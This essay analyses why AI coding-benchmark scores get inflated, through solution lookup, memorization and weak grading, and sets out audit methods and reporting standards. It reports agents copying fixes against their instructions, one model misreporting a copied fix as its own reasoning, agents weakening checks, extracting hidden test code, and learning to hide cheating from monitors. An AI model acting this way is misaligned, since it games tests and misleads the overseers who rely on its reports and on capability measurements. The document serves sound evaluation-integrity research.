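The averages add up to 25. This method, called the Shapley value, is a common way to divide a joint effect. Here it splits the nine shared tasks evenly, giving 4.5 to each cause.

The nine tasks don't have to be split evenly. Since the agent copied the fix in all of them, an auditor interested in its behaviour could assign them all to lookup, for a split of 19 and 6. Blocking the web on the same benchmark would lower the score by 10. For new tasks, whose fixes are online but not in the training data, 19 is a better guide to the drop, because the agent has no memorized fix to fall back on. An auditor who publishes 14.5 and 10.5 should therefore also publish the four scores,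 so that readers can work out the number they need.

### Adding a stricter grader

Now suppose the auditor writes better tests, which reject 5 of the 55 passes that remain after both lookup and memory are removed. The agent has then done 50 tasks properly. The inflation is 30 points, of which 25 come from lookup and memory together and 5 from weak grading.

If the auditor had only re-graded the original 80 patches, the stricter tests might have rejected fewer than five. Suppose the agent had copied the correct fix for two of these five tasks in its original run. Those copies would pass the stricter tests, so the auditor would find only three bad patches. The original tests for the two copied tasks are also too lenient, but this affects the score only when the agent writes its own fix. Re-grading a published run can therefore underestimate how much lenient grading would help the same agent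 in a closed harness.

Memory can also help a model pass tests that are too strict. In the django-14725 task, for example, GPT-5.2's knowledge of later Django releases would have been less useful if the test had been repaired.

### The runs an auditor needs

To separate the effects of lookup, memory and grading, an auditor needs four sets of runs: familiar and unfamiliar tasks, each with lookup allowed and with lookup blocked. The auditor can save every patch and grade it with both the original and the stricter tests, which gives eight scores without more runs.

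The unfamiliar tasks are the hard part to set up. New tasks may differ in difficulty, so they also require a comparison model. Rewritten tasks keep the same bugs but may interfere with lookup as well as memory, because an agent can't easily search the web for a project whose names have all changed. In the example, this could lower the 74 toward 55, and the auditor would blame memory for passes the agent lost because it couldn't find the fix.

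Chance is another problem, because the overlap combines four scores that each vary between runs. If 10% of tasks change outcome between repeat runs, a rate within the range Liu and Han found, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points for one run's score on 100 tasks and about 4.5 points for the overlap. An overlap of −9 from single runs would be only two standard deviations from zero. Five repeats of each set would reduce the standard deviation of the overlap to about 2 points, and an overlap of −9 would then be much more convincing.

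An auditor without the resources for this can remove the leak and rerun only the passes flagged from the transcripts, as Anthropic did for 11 questions. This takes fewer runs and shows how many of the flagged passes depended on the leak, though some reruns may fail by chance. It doesn't detect memorization, so if the agent copied the answer in the first run and remembers it in the rerun, the pass will look earned.

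### When only transcripts exist

Auditors often have only the transcripts, because the model is no longer available or new runs cost too much. To find leaks, Pang and colleagues run a pattern search over transcripts for suspicious requests, and they flag a run only if a model judge also confirms that the retrieved content closely matches the question. They then compare accuracy on the flagged questions with and without their filters, which an auditor with only the transcripts can't do.

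In the invented example, an auditor could conclude from the transcripts that the agent copied the fix in 40 of its 80 passes. If the audit caught every copy, then apart from chance and the loss of legitimate help, blocking lookup would remove at most those 40 passes and possibly none. Subtracting all 40 would give a score of 40, although the agent can do 50 of the tasks properly. It would also be wrong to treat the other 40 passes as clean, because 6 rest on memory and a few may have passed only because the tests were weak.

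## What goes wrong when the cause is misidentified

An evaluator who wrongly blames memorization for an inflated score might test the agents on newer bugs. If the agents were downloading published fixes instead, the score will still be too high, and the evaluator will trust it more.

A wrong diagnosis can also mislead people about the model. Someone could describe the same run as "the agent cheated", which suggests a problem with the model's behaviour, or as "the benchmark leaked", which suggests a problem with the evaluator's data.

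### Which remedies work on which causes

The table covers eight common remedies. A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so AI developers can find them and filter them out of training data.

| Remedy | Works on | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New or private tasks | Training contamination, while the tasks and fixes stay out of training data; web lookup, if the fix has never been public | Answers left in the environment; grader gaming; lenient grading |
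| Canary strings | Training contamination from marked files, if developers filter them out | Unmarked copies of the fix; solution lookup; grader gaming; lenient grading |
| Blocked web access | Lookup on the web | Lookup in history or leftover files; training contamination; grader gaming; lenient grading |
| Removed repository history | Lookup in the history | Lookup on the web or in leftover files; training contamination; grader gaming; lenient grading |
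| Grading in a clean container | Gaming through changes outside the submitted patch | Gaming inside the patch; solution lookup; training contamination; lenient grading |
| Instructions not to cheat | Some deliberate lookup and gaming | Training contamination; lenient grading; agents that ignore the instructions |
| Stronger tests | Lenient grading; gaming that produces wrong code | Correct fixes that the agent copied or remembered |
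| Training against cheating | Some deliberate lookup and gaming | Training contamination; lenient grading; cheating that the model learns to hide |

OpenAI advises benchmark authors to password-protect their datasets and model developers to filter strictly for canary strings. For a benchmark like SWE-bench, these measures cover only the benchmark's own files. The solution to each task is also in the project's repository and often in its release notes, which have no canary strings, so a model developer could remove every marked file and still train on the solution.

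Closing off the agent's environment doesn't help with memorization either, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge about SWE-Bench Pro V2's locked protocol.

A remedy can also target the right cause too narrowly. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, the agent had to write a description of a robot arm from files of its parts. Three models had downloaded a finished description, each from a different repository, so blocking any one address would have left the others open. Luo and colleagues instead blocked all external network access. Each model then got three new attempts, and the only pass was one by Fable 5.

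Prompt instructions can reduce some shortcuts, but they can't make a model forget a solution it has memorized. The security company Endor Labs tests whether agents can fix vulnerabilities without breaking the software, and its prompt forbids recovering an existing fix by any method. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, writes that this prompt has nearly ended searches of the version history. Endor Labs confirmed what it calls cheating by Fable 5 on 38 of 200 tasks, but only one case involved the version history. In four others, the agent copied a fixed version left in its environment. In the remaining 33, the model remembered the fix.

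Prompting has had mixed results even against deliberate shortcuts. Dreadnode's instructions sharply reduced cheating on hacking challenges. In a 2025 METR experiment, reprinted in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, in 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. Dreadnode's prompts named the forbidden actions and METR's were general appeals, which may explain part of the difference, though the models and tasks also differed. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, asked agents to judge the validity of each of their experiments. This didn't consistently reduce cheating, but there were only two runs for each combination of task type and size.

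Developers can also penalize cheating during training. Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites research by Alibaba's Qwen team showing that this reduces cheating without eliminating it. Rogero also cites an experiment in which researchers penalized models when a monitor found cheating in their reasoning. Some models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating, which would make later transcript audits less reliable.

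### SWE-Bench Pro's three problems

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, partly because its recall probe had found fewer and milder cases of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives "ground AI safety discussions" as one of the reasons.

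In June, Jain reported that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in most of its passes on the benchmark. This is consistent with OpenAI's February finding, because OpenAI had questioned models about what they remembered, and a model can download a fix it doesn't remember.

In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It listed defects in the tests and task descriptions, but not memorization or lookup. The withdrawal therefore didn't confirm Cursor's result, although it came only weeks later and both cast doubt on the same benchmark.

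The three problems affect scores differently:

- *Memorization* raises the scores of models that saw the fixes in training. OpenAI's probe found little of it, but it may not be negligible. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 announcement in April carried a note under its SWE-Bench Pro score about "evidence of memorization".
- *Lookup* raises the scores of agents that can reach the web or the later history and choose to search there.
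- *Broken tasks* mostly lower scores, because correct patches fail.

Fixing one of these problems can make the score less accurate if the others remain. Cursor's strict harness removed most lookup but kept the same tests, so Opus 4.8's lower score there still includes failures caused by the benchmark's broken tests. Lookup and broken tests may have partly offset each other in the original score. An evaluator who repaired the tests but left the web open would raise scores, including those already inflated by lookup.

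According to OpenAI, the best models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that must be real progress, but a reader can't tell how much without knowing what the agents could access during each run. The broken tasks don't explain the rise, since they were there from the start.

### Recall labelled as cheating

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a review of Endor Labs' leaderboard that confirmed 182 cases of cheating, 137 of them from memory. The evidence of memory is good, since some patches reproduced comments hundreds of characters long and others contained the official number of a vulnerability that the task never mentioned.

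Compagna classifies this as cheating because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can reason from the vulnerable code, and the prompt says so. But Compagna concedes that using remembered knowledge isn't necessarily wrong in ordinary programming, because human developers do it too. Endor Labs has good reason to discount these passes when it calculates a score, but they are poor evidence about the model's honesty, because a model doesn't choose its training data and may be unable to tell whether it is recalling a line of code or working it out.

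The label can change how models compare. Endor Labs found 38 cases for Fable 5, the most since it tightened its prompt, and mentioned "record cheating" in the title of its post. In five of those cases, the agent found the fix during the run. Claude Opus 4.5, using the same Claude Code harness, had 28 cases, but 24 of those came from the version history or the web, so it looks much worse than Fable 5 if only lookups are counted. Opus 4.5 apparently ran before the stricter prompt, so neither the total nor the number of lookups is a fair comparison of the two models' behaviour.

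In September, Compagna (2026) reported 17 confirmed cases for Fable 5.1, down from an updated count of 40 for Fable 5. Most of the 17 were partial recall. The drop could mean that the newer model recites less of what it saw, which would make its score more trustworthy but wouldn't show that the model is more honest.

Endor Labs also keeps some tasks whose tests follow the original fix so closely that an honest, correct patch will usually fail. It treats a pass on one of these as a sign of cheating, and five of Fable 5's 33 recall cases were on such tasks. A pass can show that an agent knew the fix, but an agent that downloaded it would pass too, so an auditor still needs the transcript to distinguish recall from downloading.

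### Lookup dismissed as a leak

The opposite mistake is to blame only the benchmark when an agent looks up the answer. A maintainer who leaves a fix in the container has made an error, but the agent still has to search for the fix and copy it.

In one Endor Labs task involving Mako, a Python library for generating web pages, Opus 4.8 found an installed copy that already had the fix, printed its source code and copied the function character for character. It then wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the transcript. Deleting the installed copy would fix the task, but a user would also want to know that an agent may misreport how it arrived at its solution.

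Similar behaviour occurs outside benchmarks. Rogero describes a study by the research organisation Transluce that found high rates of agents exaggerating their success and weakening the checks on their work in real coding sessions. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

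This evidence doesn't show that an agent that looks up a bug fix will go on to attack a website. Many users would want an agent to look for an existing fix if nobody has told it not to. The behaviour is more worrying when the agent breaks an explicit rule or hides what it did, so an audit should report the agent's instructions along with the number of lookups.

It is also a mistake to blame the model for everything, or to credit it for a change in the environment. Luo and colleagues found violations by GPT-5.6 Sol on 71 of 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and none by its successor GPT-6 Astra on 96 tasks. They don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because they hadn't made sure that both models had the same access to the network and the history. If Astra's containers had a clean history, that would partly explain why it had no violations.

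Judging intent is also hard for people. Two of the researchers independently classified 39 passes as legitimate, unearned, or unearned through a deliberate violation. They disagreed on eight, and one was consistently harsher.

### Cheating and safety thresholds

Treating every inflated pass as inability can understate what a model can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it treats these attempts:

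| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The same runs produced all three numbers. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. In Dreadnode's experiment, Opus 4.8 solved many more challenges without cheating once its prompt prohibited it, so the first assumption can be badly wrong.

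Misidentifying the cause of an inflated score matters because companies and governments use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and it doesn't consider any of the three time horizons a robust measurement. Someone who saw only the 11.3-hour time horizon might have found it more reassuring than METR did.

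For a safety decision, underestimating a model's capability is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, since an underestimate could lead a company to release the model with too few safeguards. But an overestimate can mislead too. AISI warns that a model may appear to have a capability when it has only exploited the task. Evaluators can narrow the range between the two estimates by removing the shortcut and rerunning the affected tasks. Until they do, a safety report should give the results both with the exploited attempts counted as successes and with them counted as failures. It should also describe the exploits, because extracting hidden code takes skill, even if it isn't the skill the task was meant to measure.

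### Would new private benchmarks be enough?

When a public benchmark no longer works, it could be simpler to write new tasks, keep them private and ignore the old scores than to find out what inflated them. OpenAI is investing in privately authored benchmarks, and Jain prefers those built from non-public code. The coding company Cognition built a new benchmark because earlier ones were designed for weaker models. *Introducing FrontierCode* reported that the best model at launch, Opus 4.8, scored only 13.4% on the hardest part.

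Using unpublished tasks works well against memorization, and it can also be better than cutting off web access. Jain points out that some benchmarks are meant to test how agents use the information around a real codebase, so broad access may be part of the skill being tested. Agents can still read documentation as a programmer would, but there is no published fix for them to find. An evaluator who only wants to compare the next few models may not need to know why last year's scores were wrong.

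Replacing a benchmark fixes inflated scores only if the new one protects against every cause of inflation, and being new doesn't ensure this. SWE-Bench Pro was the newer, less memorized replacement, but its containers included later commits and some of its tests accepted incomplete work. A private repository can also contain leftover files like the installed copy of Mako, and its tests can miss cases such as leap years. Shao and colleagues warn that refreshed tasks can keep the same shortcut, and that a stronger agent may find one that earlier agents missed. A low score at launch doesn't rule out these problems, because some of the few passes may be undeserved.

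Private tasks may not stay private either. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, an evaluator has to send it the tasks, and the company may keep them. Outsiders also can't check results on private tasks. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement what the tasks were or how they had been checked.

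Building a new benchmark also doesn't show whether an agent broke the rules to find answers on the old one. The agent's developer needs to know that even if nobody uses the old score again.

### What to publish with a score

Ganhotra's proposal is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score should come with an account of:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
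- which unstated requirements the tests enforce
- what the evaluator did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner subset

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. Ganhotra also criticizes OpenAI for publishing its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, outsiders could have recalculated old scores without the broken tasks, or checked whether agents looked up fixes more often on the broken ones.

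Other proposals would have evaluators report more about what happened during the run. Jain wants evaluators to decide which behaviour they are measuring and describe the harness they used. Shao and colleagues would also publish what the agent was and wasn't supposed to see, the saved transcripts, how much of the benchmark the audit covered, and the measured inflation when a comparison exists. Luo and colleagues would report the integrity gap next to the score, which would be a useful warning as long as readers don't subtract the gap from the score. Dan and colleagues recommend giving benchmarks version numbers and releasing all grades, since strong agents keep exposing new defects.

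Papers on agent benchmarks often omit details needed to diagnose an inflated score. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the costs and the failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older benchmarks that don't involve agents. None of the eight fully identified the container image, which another evaluator would need in order to check whether a fix was in the agent's environment. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone, in one pass, so the averages are rough.

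These proposals mostly concern the score. A claim about why a score is too high needs more support. At a minimum, it should include:

- *A specific cause.* "Contamination" or "leakage" isn't enough. The claim should state whether the answer came from training, the web, the history or leftover files, or whether the grader accepted wrong work.
- *A link to the pass.* For a shortcut, this means showing that the agent could reach it, used it and got credit for the result. For memory, the patch should contain distinctive details that appear in neither the task nor anything the agent read. For grading errors, somebody has to show that the accepted work is wrong.
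- *A check on the other causes.* Before blaming memory, for example, an auditor should confirm that the agent didn't download the fix or find a copy in its workspace.
- *The conditions.* These include the versions of the model, benchmark and harness, the network access and the instructions.
- *A clear count.* Readers need to know whether a percentage refers to tasks, runs or passes, how the auditor chose them, and how often the auditor's method makes mistakes.
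- *A comparison, if the claim includes an amount of inflation.* The evaluator should change only the suspected cause and repeat the runs often enough to rule out chance.

One of Endor Labs' examples comes close to meeting this standard for a single patch. In a task from the numerical library NumPy, Fable 5 read one file and reproduced 34 lines of the original fix exactly, including an odd comment about what the code "really should" do. Compagna reasonably attributes that patch to memory. This doesn't show whether Fable 5 could have fixed the bug without remembering the patch, which would have to be tested on a version of the task that the model doesn't recognize.
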